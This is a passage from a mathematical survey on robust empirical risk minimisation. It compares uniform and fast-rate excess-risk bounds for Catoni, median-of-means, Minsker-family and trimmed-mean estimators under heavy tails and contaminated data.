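Heavy tails can spoil ordinary averages, but W describes those averages only in expectation. In the one-covariate regression with rare noise of ±10,000, least squares has an excess risk of 1 with probability about 0.0001, which adds only about 0.0001 to the expected excess risk. A robust estimator can therefore have a high-confidence bound that contains W even when the ordinary average has no comparable bound.

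### Catoni's estimator and chaining

Brownlees and colleagues minimised Catoni's estimate over F and bounded the excess risk by chaining. Chaining approximates the class by a sequence of increasingly fine finite sets and reaches each predictor through steps from one set to the next. There are many more steps between the finer sets, but each changes the loss by less, so the combined bound can stay finite for an infinite class.

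Chaining needs the error to behave like an average, and Catoni's estimate does not, because it solves a nonlinear equation. Brownlees and colleagues avoid this difficulty by holding y fixed in that equation, slightly above L(f*). For fixed y, the quantity (Δ/N) Σ ψ((ℓ_f(X_i) − y)/Δ) is an average of independent terms, and they apply chaining to it. With Δ = √(Nv/(2s)), where v is a known upper bound on the variance of every loss, the result is

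excess risk ≤ 12√(2vs/N) + C(s + log 2)·(γ₂/√N + γ₁/N),

with failure probability 3e^(-s), once N is large enough. Both γ₂ and γ₁ add up the sizes of the chaining steps. For γ₂, the size of a step is the root-mean-square difference between two losses, and for γ₁ it is the largest difference at any possible data point.

The theorem is useful only when γ₁ is finite, which can happen even if the losses are unbounded. Under absolute loss |Y − g(Z)|, for example, the losses of two bounded predictors differ by a bounded amount however large the noise is. Under squared loss, the difference grows with the noise, so γ₁ is infinite if the noise is unbounded. A second theorem in the same paper replaces the distance used in γ₁ with one measured on the sample, so the learner must bound a random quantity.

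The confidence parameter also multiplies the class-size term instead of adding to it. At a failure probability of around 0.0001, this makes the term about ten times larger. The analysis covers only clean data, and it uses the widest version of ψ, which lets a single outlier move the estimate arbitrarily far.

### Classification by median-of-means

Lecué, Lerasle and Mathieu (2018) allow outliers in *Robust classification via MOM minimization*, which concerns predicting labels of +1 or −1. They first show that ordinary ERM is fairly robust when the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A single point can then change the average loss by at most 1/N, so O outliers add only order O/N to the excess risk. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, the slow rate √(d/N) still holds if O is at most of order √(dN), which is 500 for d = 25 and N = 10,000.

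But minimising this loss is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, so practical methods replace it with a convex loss such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − Y·f(Z)) or the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−Y·f(Z))). Both are unbounded, so one badly placed point can dominate the average loss.

Lecué and colleagues therefore minimise the median-of-means of the convex loss. They assume that the root-mean-square size of each predictor's output is at most θ, and that the loss changes no faster than the prediction, as is true of both examples. The clean points are independent draws, and the outliers are arbitrary. With k > 4O blocks,

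excess risk ≤ max(16R(F)/N, 8θ√(k/N)),

with failure probability 2exp(−2(1/4 − O/k)²k). Here R(F) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the predictions can match random signs, and R(F)/N plays the same role as W.

The number of blocks k sets both the confidence level and the tolerance for outliers in this bound. With 10,000 clean points, 80 blocks give a failure probability just below 0.0001, and the second term is about 0.72θ. If 100 of the points are outliers, the same confidence requires about 625 blocks, and the second term rises to 2θ. Because k must exceed 4O, √(k/N) is always above 2√ε, so contamination adds a term of order √ε to the bound.

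The proof does not extend to fast rates, which Lecué and colleagues attribute to the nonlinearity of the median. Their simulations nevertheless seem to show fast rates.

### Minsker's uniform bound

Minsker proved a bound for his family of estimators in which the confidence level and the number of blocks are separate. Mathieu and Minsker restate it as Theorem 2.1 of their paper. For predictor f, L̂(f) is the estimate from that family based on L_j(f), the average losses of f on the blocks j = 1, …, k. Let σ be the largest standard deviation of any loss in the class, let G be the largest value of G(n,Δ) over the class, and let Δ′ be the larger of Δ and σ. Then there are absolute constants c and C such that, with failure probability 2e^(-s),

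sup_f |L̂(f) − L(f)| ≤ C[(Δ′/Δ)(W + σ√(s/N)) + Δ′(√n(s + O)/N + G/√n)],

provided that

(√n/Δ)(W + σ√(s/N)) + G + (s + O)/k ≤ c.

By the factor-two inequality, the excess risk of f̂ satisfies the same bound with a larger C.

When Δ is at least σ, the ratio Δ′/Δ is 1 and the bound becomes

C(W + σ√(s/N) + Δ√n(s + O)/N + ΔG/√n).

This is the bound for a single mean, with W added and σ and G taken over the whole class. The first two terms are what one would hope for from ordinary averages of well-behaved losses. The term with s + O comes from limiting the influence of each block, and the last term is the bias. Reducing Δ reduces the effect of outliers only until Δ reaches σ. Below that, the factor Δ′ stays at σ and the ratio Δ′/Δ grows.

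The side condition keeps the estimator in the range where the analysis works. The error on clean data, W + σ√(s/N), must be small compared with Δ/√n, the distance at which a block average starts to lose influence. The bias must also be small, and outliers may corrupt only a small fraction of the blocks. If W shrinks like N^(-1/2), the clean-data part of the condition holds once √k·Δ is a large enough multiple of σ and s is a small enough fraction of k.

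The proof uses the sum Σ_j ρ′(√n(L_j(f) − y)/Δ), which decreases as y grows and crosses zero at the estimate. If the sum is negative at y = L(f) + z and positive at y = L(f) − z for every f simultaneously, then every estimate lies within z of its target. For normally distributed block averages and Δ ≥ σ, a shift of z changes the expected value of each term by at least 0.09·z√n/Δ. The total change must outweigh the combined effect of random fluctuations, the departure from normality (at most 2G per block) and the outliers (at most 2 per spoiled block).

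The truncation function ρ′ never exceeds 2, so a concentration inequality for bounded variables applies to the supremum over the whole class, however heavy the tails of the losses. The slope of ρ′ is at most 1, so a contraction argument bounds the expected supremum of the truncated terms by a multiple of W. This proof does not cover the classical median-of-means, which corresponds to ρ(z) = |z|, because the derivative of |z| jumps at zero.

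### What the learner gains when s is separate from k

For comparison, Minsker quotes a uniform bound of order W + σ√(k/N) for the classical median-of-means, with failure probability e^(-ck). Using more blocks to protect against outliers increases the σ√(k/N) term, even if the data contain few outliers and a moderate confidence level would be enough.

Suppose that the sample has 10,000 clean points and 10 outliers, that the failure parameter s is 9.2, and that the losses have three finite moments with κ = 1. The figures here omit W and all constants. With 100 blocks, the classical bound is 0.1σ. In Minsker's bound with Δ = σ, chance contributes 0.03σ, the term with s + O adds about 0.02σ, and the bias adds 0.01σ, for a total of 0.06σ. With 400 blocks, the classical bound doubles to 0.2σ. Minsker's bound stays at 0.06σ if the learner also doubles Δ, because the last two terms depend on n and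 Δ only through Δ√n.

The same choice of Δ and k can also serve many confidence levels. If the data are clean, the third moment is finite, Δ is near σ, and k is well below √N, then Minsker's bound reduces to W + σ√(s/N) for all s up to a constant multiple of k.

In return, the learner has to choose Δ, which the classical median-of-means does not require. The choice does not need to be precise when the data are clean and the third moment is finite. With blocks of one point and κ = 1, any Δ between σ(N/s)^(1/4) and σ√(N/s) gives the same order of error. For N = 10,000 and s = 9.2, that range is about 5.7σ to 33σ.

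### Tuning for a fixed fraction of outliers

The upper end of that range is a poor choice when outliers are present. With n = 1 and Δ = σ√(N/s), the setting closest to Catoni's, the contamination term is

Δ·O/N = σε√(N/s).

For a fixed ε, this grows with the sample size. If 1% of the data are outliers and s = 9.2, it is 0.33σ for 10,000 points and 3.3σ for a million. The estimator itself has this weakness, not just the bound. Outliers more than Δ above the estimate each have the maximum influence on it, and together they move it by about εΔ. Mathieu and Minsker write the error from outliers in this setting as σO/√N, where O is the number of outliers. This is harmless only if O stays bounded or grows more slowly than √N.

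Choosing Δ = σ/√ε instead keeps the cost fixed. The outliers then contribute εΔ = σ√ε. When only the variance is finite, G is at most a constant times σ²/Δ², so the bias ΔG is at most of order σ²/Δ = σ√ε as well. If s is larger than O, the learner can use Δ = σ√(N/(s + O)). Either way, the excess risk is at most of order

W + σ√(s/N) + σ√ε.

With 1% contamination, Δ is 10σ at every sample size.

If all the losses have three finite moments, balancing outliers against bias as for a single mean reduces the last term to σκ^(1/3)ε^(2/3), where κ now denotes its largest value over the class.

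At 1% contamination and κ = 1, single points with Δ = 4.6σ and blocks of 22 points with Δ = σ again have the same error bound, but single points satisfy the side condition more easily. With 10,000 points, outliers spoil at most 1% of the blocks when each block is a single point, and up to about 22% when each has 22 points. The bound on G is also about 20 times larger with 22-point blocks. Since the theorem does not specify the small constant c, single points with the larger Δ are the safer choice here.

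"Slow" therefore describes how the excess risk depends on N, not on ε. In general, W and σ√(s/N) still shrink no faster than N^(-1/2), while the contamination term can be of order ε^(2/3).

### The trimmed mean over a whole class

Oliveira and Resende proved a uniform bound for the trimmed mean under strong contamination. For each predictor, the learner drops r losses at each end. When ε is at most 1/4,

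r = ⌊εN⌋ + max(⌈s + log 2⌉, ⌈εN/2⌉).

For 10,000 points, 1% contamination and a failure probability of 0.0001, r is 150. The points dropped can be different for every predictor, since a data point that is extreme for one may be ordinary for another. Let ν_p now stand for the largest value, over all f in F, of (E|ℓ_f(X) − L(f)|^p)^(1/p). With failure probability e^(-s), the largest error over the class is at most a constant times

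W + min over 1 ≤ q ≤ 2 of ν_q((s + log 3)/N)^(1−1/q) + min over p ≥ 1 of ν_p ε^(1−1/p).

The last term adjusts to the tails, as it does for a single mean, from order √ε with two finite moments to ε^(3/4) with four. Up to constants, neither of the last two terms can be smaller in general, because the lower bounds for a single mean apply to the hardest predictor in the class. Oliveira and Resende report that W is known to be necessary only when estimating the mean of a Gaussian vector.

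The table compares the assumptions behind the four uniform bounds.

| Estimator | Adversary | Finite moments | Contamination term | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni's (Brownlees and colleagues) | None | 2 | None | Bound on the variance, s |
| Median-of-means (Lecué and colleagues) | Additive | 2, for the predictions | √ε | Bound on O, s |
| Minsker's family (Mathieu and Minsker) | Additive | 2 + δ, with δ from 0 to 1 | ε^((1+δ)/(2+δ)) | Bound on ε, approximate σ, suitable Δ |
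| Trimmed mean (Oliveira and Resende) | Strong | Any p > 1 | ε^(1−1/p) | Bound on ε, s |

The trimmed mean allows the stronger adversary, needs weaker moments and does not require the learner to know σ. However, the proven constant is 768 for ε up to 1/4, with W multiplied by a further 8. With two finite moments and 1% contamination, the bound on the contamination error is therefore about 77σ. The theorem establishes the correct order of the error, but its constants are too large to give a practical error bar.

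When each block contains one point, the three-moment limit on Minsker's result can be removed for a class of predictors, as it can for a single mean. The bias of L̂(f) is not random, so the direct calculation for truncated single points bounds it for each f separately, and a suitable Δ gives ν_p ε^(1−1/p) for the whole class.

### Losses with infinite variance

Suppose that the losses have only 1 + r finite moments, with 0 < r < 1, so that their variance may be infinite. Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky (2023), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance*, extended the analysis of Brownlees and colleagues to this case. They replace the term x²/2 in Catoni's bounds on ψ with a multiple of |x|^(1+r), take Δ of order (N/s)^(1/(1+r)), and obtain an excess risk of order

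N^(−r/(1+r)).

If the noise in a squared-loss regression has a finite third moment, the loss has a finite moment of order 1.5, so r = 1/2 and the rate is N^(-1/3). Halving the error then takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the slow rate N^(-1/2).

Standard chaining needs the differences between terms to have finite second moments, but the differences between these losses may not. Fang and colleagues use a ψ that satisfies |ψ(x) − ψ(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^((1+r)/2), so the squared difference in ψ is at most a multiple of |x − y|^(1+r), whose expectation is finite. Some limitations of the previous theorem remain, since s still multiplies the size of the class and the data must be clean. Their bound for squared loss also contains a term that grows polynomially in the inverse failure probability, so it does not provide the high confidence that motivates robust estimation.

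For median-of-means, Brownlees and colleagues had described bounds based on finite approximations of the class as an open challenge in 2015. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, proved such a bound for losses with 1 + r moments, where r may also equal 1. To estimate every mean in the class to within τ on clean data, it is enough to have a sample of order

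(V/τ^(1+r))^(1/r)·(log K + s),

where V bounds the central moments of order 1 + r. K is the number of functions in a finite approximation of the class, which has to be accurate on most blocks but not on all of them. For fixed K, the error is again of order N^(−r/(1+r)).

Their argument compares the sample with an imaginary second sample. If the median-of-means fails for some f, at least half of its block averages are wrong, while only a few are likely to be wrong for the same f in the second sample. Randomly swapping matching blocks between the two samples would rarely produce such an imbalance, and the probability stays small when summed over all K functions.

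The explicit constants are again too large for practical use. Under finite variance, the theorem guarantees an error of one standard deviation only with at least about 7,000 blocks of 102,400 points each, or some 700 million points.

Neither of these results covers outliers, but the trimmed-mean theorem does. Setting p = q = 1 + r gives an error of order

W + ν_(1+r)·((s/N)^(r/(1+r)) + ε^(r/(1+r)))

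under strong contamination. At r = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, the last power of ε is about 0.22, compared with 0.1 under finite variance. W itself can also shrink more slowly than N^(-1/2) when the variance is infinite.

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, obtained the same exponents for a different goal. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in the worst fraction a of cases, for instance the worst 5%. It equals the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

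t + (1/a)·E max(ℓ_f(X) − t, 0),

which makes it a problem of estimating means over both f and t. They truncate these losses, apply median-of-means, and consider an oblivious adversary, who corrupts a fraction ε of the points without having seen the sample. The largest error over the class is then of order

(1/a)·((d log N/N)^(r/(1+r)) + ε^(r/(1+r))),

where d measures the complexity of the class. For the worst 5% of cases, the factor 1/a is 20. The failure probability does not appear on the right-hand side, so the theorem does not show what higher confidence costs.

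This rate probably does not require the weaker adversary. One could apply the trimmed-mean theorem to the losses max(ℓ_f(X) − t, 0), and minimising over t cannot increase the largest error. That should give the same power of ε even when the adversary sees the sample before replacing points.

Mulumudi and colleagues also state a bound for the untruncated empirical version that depends on the failure probability only through its logarithm. That bound cannot hold in general. Let r = 1/2 and N = 10,000, and consider a loss that equals about 136,000 with probability 2·10^(-8) and 0 otherwise, so that its moment of order 1.5 is 1. With probability about 0.0002, the sample contains one such loss, which makes the empirical value about 13.6/a. The true value is about 0.003/a, and the stated bound allows an error above 0.2/a with probability at most 0.0001. The counterexample does not affect the robust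 estimator, which truncates such a loss before averaging.

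## What makes a rate faster than one over root N possible

The slow-rate bounds depend on the largest estimation error anywhere in F, so they cannot shrink faster than N^(-1/2). But choosing between f̂ and f* depends only on the error in the estimated difference between their risks, which can be much smaller because any error common to both estimates cancels.

The one-covariate regression shows the cancellation. Write u = v − v*. The loss at a data point is (η − uZ)² = η² − 2uZη + u², so the error of the sample average is

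L_N(v) − L(v) = [(1/N) Σ η_i² − E η²] − 2u·(1/N) Σ Z_iη_i.

With standard normal noise and 10,000 points, the bracket has a standard deviation of about 0.014, but the bracket is the same for every v, so it doesn't affect which v minimises the average. The other term has a standard deviation of 0.02|u|, which shrinks to zero as v approaches v*. Since the excess risk is u², v can do at least as well as v* on the sample only if u² is at most four times the square of (1/N) Σ Z_iη_i. That limit is about 0.0004 on average, far below the bracket's standard deviation of 0.014.

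For ERM on clean data in general, L_N(f̂) ≤ L_N(f*), and therefore

L(f̂) − L(f*) ≤ [L(f̂) − L(f*)] − [L_N(f̂) − L_N(f*)].

The right-hand side is the error in estimating the mean of the loss difference ℓ_f̂ − ℓ_f*. Localisation means bounding this error separately for predictors close to f*, where the loss difference has small variance.

### The Bernstein condition

This argument needs a link between excess risk and variance. The Bernstein condition supplies it by requiring that

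Var(ℓ_f(X) − ℓ_f*(X)) ≤ D²·(L(f) − L(f*)).

Mathieu and Minsker require this condition only for predictors whose excess risk is below some fixed level. Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, explains the condition's effect by treating f̂ as if it were fixed. The error in the loss difference is then about the standard deviation of that difference divided by √N. If x is the excess risk, the condition gives x ≤ D√(x/N), and so x ≤ D²/N.

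A weaker version replaces the excess risk on the right with its power τ, where 0 < τ ≤ 1. The same calculation then gives

x ≤ (D²/N)^(1/(2−τ)).

With τ = 1/2 the rate is N^(-2/3), or about 0.002 for 10,000 points. At τ = 0 the condition holds for every bounded loss (*PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, 2019), and the formula gives the slow rate. In *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, Grünwald and Mehta (2016) obtained the same rates, up to logarithmic factors, for unbounded losses and simple classes. They used separate conditions on the two tails of the loss difference, but when the losses may have polynomial tails, their bound is only on the expected excess risk.

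The condition concerns the loss difference because the loss itself can vary even at f*. *Algorithmic Stability I* gives the example of classification with noisy labels. If 10% of labels are flipped at random and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 otherwise, the best classifier's loss has variance 0.09. Improving f̂ cannot reduce this variance, but the variance of ℓ_f̂ − ℓ_f* still falls to zero as f̂ approaches f*.

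### Local fluctuations and the critical radius

Since f̂ depends on the sample, the proof needs a bound for all nearby predictors at once. Let F(δ) contain the predictors with excess risk at most δ. Mathieu and Minsker define the local fluctuation function

ω(δ) = E sup over f in F(δ) of |(1/√N) Σ [(ℓ_f − ℓ_f*)(X_i) − E(ℓ_f − ℓ_f*)(X)]|.

The largest error among these predictors is therefore ω(δ)/√N on average. The critical radius δ̄ is, up to constants, the level at which this error equals δ. More exactly, for Δ ≥ σ, it is the smallest δ such that

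C·ω(δ)/(√N·δ) ≤ 1/7,

where C depends only on ρ, and an upper bound for which ω(δ)/δ decreases in δ takes the place of ω(δ) itself.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose f̂ has excess risk δ above δ̄. The error in its loss difference must then be at least δ, or f* would have the smaller average loss. But above δ̄ the typical error is only a fraction of δ. This argument controls only the expected fluctuations, so a concentration inequality is needed to get a bound at a given confidence level. For losses bounded by M, van der Laan bounds the excess risk by order D²(r² + M²s/N), with failure probability e^(-s). Here r² is the critical radius before multiplication by D², and D and M are at least 1.

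For linear predictors with d coefficients, δ̄ follows from a short calculation. If the loss changes no faster than the prediction, a contraction argument reduces ω(δ) to the expected supremum of

|(1/√N) Σ ε_j h(Z_j)|,

where the ε_j are random signs and h = f − f* has root-mean-square size at most D√δ. Write h as a combination of d functions that have mean square 1 and are orthogonal on average. The vector of weights has length at most D√δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the supremum is at most D√δ times the length of a vector whose d coordinates each have variance 1. The expected length is at most √d, so ω(δ) is at most of order D√(δd). Solving D√(δd/N) = δ gives

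δ̄ of order D²d/N.

With 25 coefficients, 10,000 points and D = 1, this is 0.0025, while the bound on W in the slow-rate theorem was 0.05. The calculation uses only second moments of the covariates.

Larger classes have larger critical radii. The table lists upper bounds that van der Laan collected, converted to this notation with D and all constants set to 1.

| Class of predictors | Order of ω(δ) | Order of δ̄ | δ̄ at N = 10,000 |
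|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 25 coefficients | √(25δ) | 25/N | 0.0025 |
| Linear, 5 of 1,000 coefficients nonzero | √(31δ) | 31/N | 0.0031 |
| One variable, smoothness of order 2 | δ^(3/8) | N^(-4/5) | 0.0006 |
| One variable, bounded variation | δ^(1/4) | N^(-2/3) | 0.0022 |
| Three variables, smoothness of order 2 | δ^(1/8) | N^(-4/7) | 0.0052 |

The Bernstein condition holds with τ = 1 in every row, but the last three rates are slower than 1/N. The size of a class can therefore slow the rate, as can a weak link between variance and excess risk.

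### Squared loss

Suppose that Y = f*(Z) + η, where η has mean zero and variance σ_η² and is independent of Z. With h = f − f*, the loss difference is

(η − h(Z))² − η² = h(Z)² − 2ηh(Z).

Its expectation, the excess risk, is E h(Z)². Its variance is Var(h(Z)²) + 4σ_η²·E h(Z)², because the two terms are uncorrelated. If no two predictors in the class differ by more than b at any point, then Var(h(Z)²) ≤ b²·E h(Z)², and the Bernstein condition holds with

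D² = b² + 4σ_η².

Mathieu and Minsker give D = √2 for this case, but their argument bounds the distance between the predictors, not the variance of the loss difference. No single value of D can work for every problem, because D² depends on the units of Y. Measuring Y in centimetres instead of metres multiplies that variance by 10⁸ and the excess risk by 10⁴, so D² must grow by a factor of 10⁴. In the one-covariate regression with noise variance 1, h² is constant and D is exactly 2. Correcting D changes the constant but not the rate, since δ̄ is proportional to D² in the linear calculation.

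Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) note in *Deep learning* that the condition can also hold when the true regression function lies outside F, if F is convex. Then f* is the point of F closest to the regression function in root-mean-square distance. Because F is convex, the direction from f* to any other point of F cannot make an acute angle with the direction from f* to the regression function, so E h(Z)² is at most the excess risk. If the residual Y − f*(Z) has a conditional second moment of at most m² given Z, the inequality (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y² then gives D² ≤ 2b² + 8m².

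These constants involve only two moments of the noise. The eight moments in Mathieu and Minsker's result for squared loss come from their robust estimates of the losses, not from the Bernstein condition. Heavy-tailed covariates, however, can make the condition fail. If h(Z) = uZ and Z has a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment, the loss difference has infinite variance for every u ≠ 0, so no D is large enough to satisfy the condition.

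### Logistic, hinge and absolute loss

Logistic loss is less curved when predictions are extreme. For convex classes with |f(z)| ≤ B, Mathieu and Minsker state the condition with D = 2e^B. Combining slope and curvature, a general method that van der Laan describes, gives a smaller constant. On [−B, B], the squared slope is at most 1/(1 + e^(-B))² and the curvature is at least e^(-B)/(1 + e^(-B))². The variance is at most the squared-slope bound times E h(Z)², and the excess risk is at least half the curvature bound times E h(Z)². Dividing the first by the second gives D² = 2e^B. For B = 3, which allows predicted probabilities between about 5% and 95%, D² is about 40, compared with about 1,600 when D = 2e^B. Both constants grow exponentially with the range of the predictions.

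Hinge loss has no curvature, so the condition has to come from the labels. Let g(z) = E[Y | Z = z] and assume that |g(Z)| ≥ g₀ > 0. With g₀ = 0.8, for example, the likelier label has probability at least 0.9 everywhere. Suppose also that predictions lie in [−1, 1] and that F contains the best classifier, f* = sign(g). The hinge loss is then 1 − Y·f(Z), and the excess risk is

E[|g(Z)|·|h(Z)|] ≥ g₀·E|h(Z)|.

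Since |h| ≤ 2, the variance of the loss difference is at most E h(Z)² ≤ 2E|h(Z)|, so D² = 2/g₀. Mathieu and Minsker state D = 1/√(2g₀), which makes D² four times smaller. That is too small here, because if |g| = g₀ on a region of small probability p, a predictor that reverses f* there has excess risk 2g₀p and a loss difference with variance close to 4p.

If g can come arbitrarily close to zero, a weaker condition may still hold. For example, if |g(Z)| is uniform on [0, 1] and x is the excess risk, then E|h(Z)| is at most x/t + 2t for any threshold t. Choosing t of order √x makes this bound of order √x, so τ = 1/2 and the rate for a simple class is N^(-2/3).

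Requiring curvature over the whole class can be too restrictive, as Chinot, Lecué and Lerasle (2019) show in *Robust statistical learning with Lipschitz and convex loss functions* for losses whose slope is at most L. If E h(Z)² ≤ A·(excess risk) for every f, then E h(Z)² ≤ AL·√(E h(Z)²), so every predictor lies within distance AL of f*. This rules out linear functions with unrestricted coefficients. They therefore require the inequality only at a distance from f* that matches the rate they want to prove.

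The local version covers absolute loss |Y − f(Z)|, which has zero curvature except at a corner, because averaging over Y smooths the corner. If the conditional density of Y is at least α near f*(Z), and the predictors satisfy a mild moment condition, then D² is of order 1/α. The noise can have very heavy tails, such as those of the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, as long as enough of it falls near the median.

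### Two predictors that are almost tied

The condition fails when two very different predictors have nearly the same expected loss. Let Y equal 1 with probability 0.505 and −1 otherwise, and let F contain only the constant predictors 1 and −1. Under squared loss, predicting −1 has an excess risk of 4·E Y = 0.04. The difference between the two predictors' losses is 4Y, which has a variance of about 16. With 10,000 points, the average of Y has mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. It is therefore negative with probability about 0.16, and ERM then picks −1, the wrong predictor.

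If the mean of Y is 1/√N at each sample size, the same thing happens for every large N, with an excess risk of 4/√N. The smallest valid D² is about 4√N, so the fast bound D²/N becomes 4/√N. For any fixed distribution with a positive mean, the probability of an error eventually falls exponentially in N. The slow rate therefore limits what ERM can guarantee for all distributions at once.

Lecué and Mendelson (2010), in *Sharper lower bounds on the performance of the empirical risk minimization algorithm*, study this problem for general classes under squared loss, without noise. They start from a target function for which several predictors in F are tied for best. Moving the target by order 1/√N towards one of them makes that predictor the unique best, but ERM still has an excess risk of at least c/√N with constant probability. The constant c can be larger if the set of tied predictors is richer.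 *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates* (2014) describes a corresponding weakness in the best known fast-rate upper bounds, whose constants grow without limit as the distribution approaches one with several minimisers.

Making F convex removes the tie in the example. If F contains every constant between −1 and 1, f* is the constant 0.01, ERM returns the sample mean, and the excess risk averages about 0.0001. Fast rates can also hold for a given distribution despite exact ties. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) uses a version of the condition that compares each predictor with a suitable minimiser, which may differ between predictors.

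### Why robust estimates break the argument

ERM can still fail under heavy tails when the critical radius is small, because ω(δ), like W, describes only average fluctuations. In the regression with rare noise of ±10,000, for example, D² = 4 and δ̄ is of order 1/N, yet least squares occasionally fails badly. A fast rate at high confidence requires replacing the average with a robust estimate, but doing so removes the property that localisation depends on.

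The difference between two sample averages is the average of the differences. Robust estimates are nonlinear and lack this property. Suppose f has average losses of 3, 4 and 8 on three blocks, and f* has average losses of 1, 5 and 6 on the same blocks. The medians are 4 and 5, so comparing the median-of-means estimates favours f. But the block differences are 2, −1 and 2, and their median of 2 favours f*. With ordinary averages, both calculations give a difference of 1.

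For a robust estimate L̂, it is still true that

L(f̂) − L(f*) ≤ [L(f̂) − L(f*)] − [L̂(f̂) − L̂(f*)].

But the right-hand side is now the difference between two separate errors, each typically of order σ/√N even on clean data, rather than the error in estimating the mean of ℓ_f̂ − ℓ_f*. The Bernstein condition makes the variance of the loss difference small, but it does not directly control this quantity. The standard proof therefore fails at its first step, before ω(δ) or δ̄ appears.

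In the regression example, the η_i² terms no longer cancel exactly after truncation. Each term's contribution depends on how far the loss or block average containing it lies from the centre, and that distance changes with v. Truncation can also introduce different biases for f̂ and f*.

The errors may still cancel. If f is close to f*, the block averages of their losses are also close, and a smooth truncation function has almost the same effect on both. Mathieu and Minsker make this precise by approximating the robust estimate with a nearly linear expression and bounding the remainder. Chinot and colleagues avoid the problem by applying median-of-means directly to the loss differences.

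## Fast rates from minimising the robust risk directly

Mathieu and Minsker prove that the simplest robust procedure, which picks the predictor f̂ with the smallest estimate L̂(f), can still have a fast rate. Although L̂ is not linear, its errors at f̂ and f* largely cancel. The part that does not cancel shrinks more slowly than 1/N, so the best rate they guarantee is N^(-2/3) or N^(-3/4), depending on the tails of the losses. Brownlees and colleagues had obtained only slow rates for minimisers of Catoni's estimate.

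### The two theorems

Both theorems concern Minsker's family of estimators, with k blocks of n points and truncation scale Δ = Mσ, where σ is the largest standard deviation of any loss in the class and M is at least 1. The function ρ must satisfy the conditions of the slow-rate theorem and have five continuous derivatives. Huber's function is not smooth enough, because the slope of ρ′ jumps from 1 to 0. Mathieu and Minsker smooth it by averaging a Huber function with its cap at 3/2 over a window of width 1. They regard the extra derivatives as a technical requirement that is probably unnecessary.

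The theorems also assume the Bernstein condition near f* and an upper bound on the local fluctuation function ω(δ) that grows no faster than a power of δ with exponent below 1. For linear predictors, the exponent is 1/2. The side condition of the slow-rate theorem must also hold, so s and O can be at most a small fraction of k.

Theorem 2.2 needs only a finite variance for every loss. With failure probability 10e^(-s),

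excess risk ≤ δ̄ + C[D²(1/(M²n) + (s + O)/N) + σM√n·(1/(M⁴n) + (s + O)/N)].

Theorem 2.3 assumes four finite moments. Let β be the largest value over the class of (E(ℓ_f(X) − L(f))⁴)^(1/4), divided by σ. With the same failure probability,

excess risk ≤ δ̄ + C(D² + σM√n)·(β⁶/(M⁴n²) + (s + O)/N).

C depends only on ρ in both bounds, but Mathieu and Minsker give no numerical value for C. Because of the factor 10, a failure probability of 0.0001 requires s ≈ 11.5, compared with 9.2 without it.

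Most of the terms depend on n and M only through x = M√n. The table lists them in that form, up to constants, and shows where each one arises in the proof.

| Source of the error | Two finite moments | Four finite moments |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuations of the loss differences near f* | δ̄ + D²s/N | δ̄ + D²s/N |
| Limited but nonzero influence of each block | σx(s + O)/N | σx(s + O)/N |
| Different truncation biases at f̂ and f* | D²/x² | D²β⁶/x⁴ + σβ⁴/x³ |
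| Squared bias left over by the linear approximation | σ/(M²x) | σβ⁶/(M²x³) |

Another term, D²O/N, arises because the effect of outliers after truncation differs slightly between f̂ and f*. Theorem 2.3 combines the two terms containing x³ into σβ⁶/x³, which is at least as large as either because β and M are at least 1.

### A robust estimate is almost an average

The proof starts from the equation that defines the estimate. Write err(f) = L̂(f) − L(f) for its error, and

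u_j(f) = √n(L_j(f) − L(f))/Δ

for the scaled deviation of block j. The error then solves

Σ_j ρ′(u_j(f) − √n·err(f)/Δ) = 0.

If err(f) is small compared with Δ/√n, a Taylor expansion around u_j(f) gives an approximate solution. Let A(f) be the average of ρ′(u_j(f)) over the k blocks, and let a(f) be the expected value of ρ″(u_j(f)) for a clean block. Then

err(f) = (Δ/√n)·A(f)/a(f) + rem(f).

Statisticians call this a Bahadur-type representation, after R. R. Bahadur's 1966 work on sample quantiles. Its main term is an average of k bounded quantities, one per block, divided by a number that does not depend on the sample. If no block is truncated, then ρ′(u) = u and a(f) = 1, so the main term equals the error of the ordinary average and the remainder is zero.

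The number a(f) is roughly the share of blocks that truncation does not change. It must not be close to zero, because dividing by it would then inflate the error. For normally distributed block averages and Δ ≥ σ, it is at least 0.68, the probability that a normal variable lies within one standard deviation of its mean.

The remainder has two parts, each a product of two small quantities. The first is err(f) times the difference between the sample average of ρ″(u_j(f)) and a(f). The second is of order (√n/Δ)·err(f)². For example, with 10,000 clean points, blocks of one point and Δ = 10σ, the error at a fixed predictor is typically about 0.01σ, so the second part is about 0.00001σ.

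### Bounding what does not cancel

Write δ̂ for the excess risk of f̂. Because L̂(f̂) ≤ L̂(f*),

δ̂ ≤ err(f*) − err(f̂).

Substituting the representation turns the right-hand side into a difference between two nearly linear terms, plus two remainders. The nearly linear part is

(Δ/√n)·|A(f̂)/a(f̂) − A(f*)/a(f*)|.

Most of this comes from the difference A(f̂) − A(f*), which has a random component, a bias and a contribution from outliers.

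The random component behaves almost as it does for ordinary averages. The slope of ρ′ is at most 1, so truncation never moves two numbers farther apart. The difference between ρ′(u_j(f)) and ρ′(u_j(f*)) therefore has variance at most Var(ℓ_f(X) − ℓ_f*(X))/Δ². A contraction argument then bounds the expected supremum over all predictors with excess risk at most δ. Multiplied by Δ/√n, this bound is of order ω(δ)/√N, the same quantity that defines δ̄ in the classical theory. Talagrand's concentration inequality gives a high-confidence bound by adding the terms D√(δs/N) and Δ√n·s/N, the second of which reflects the largest contribution a single block can make.

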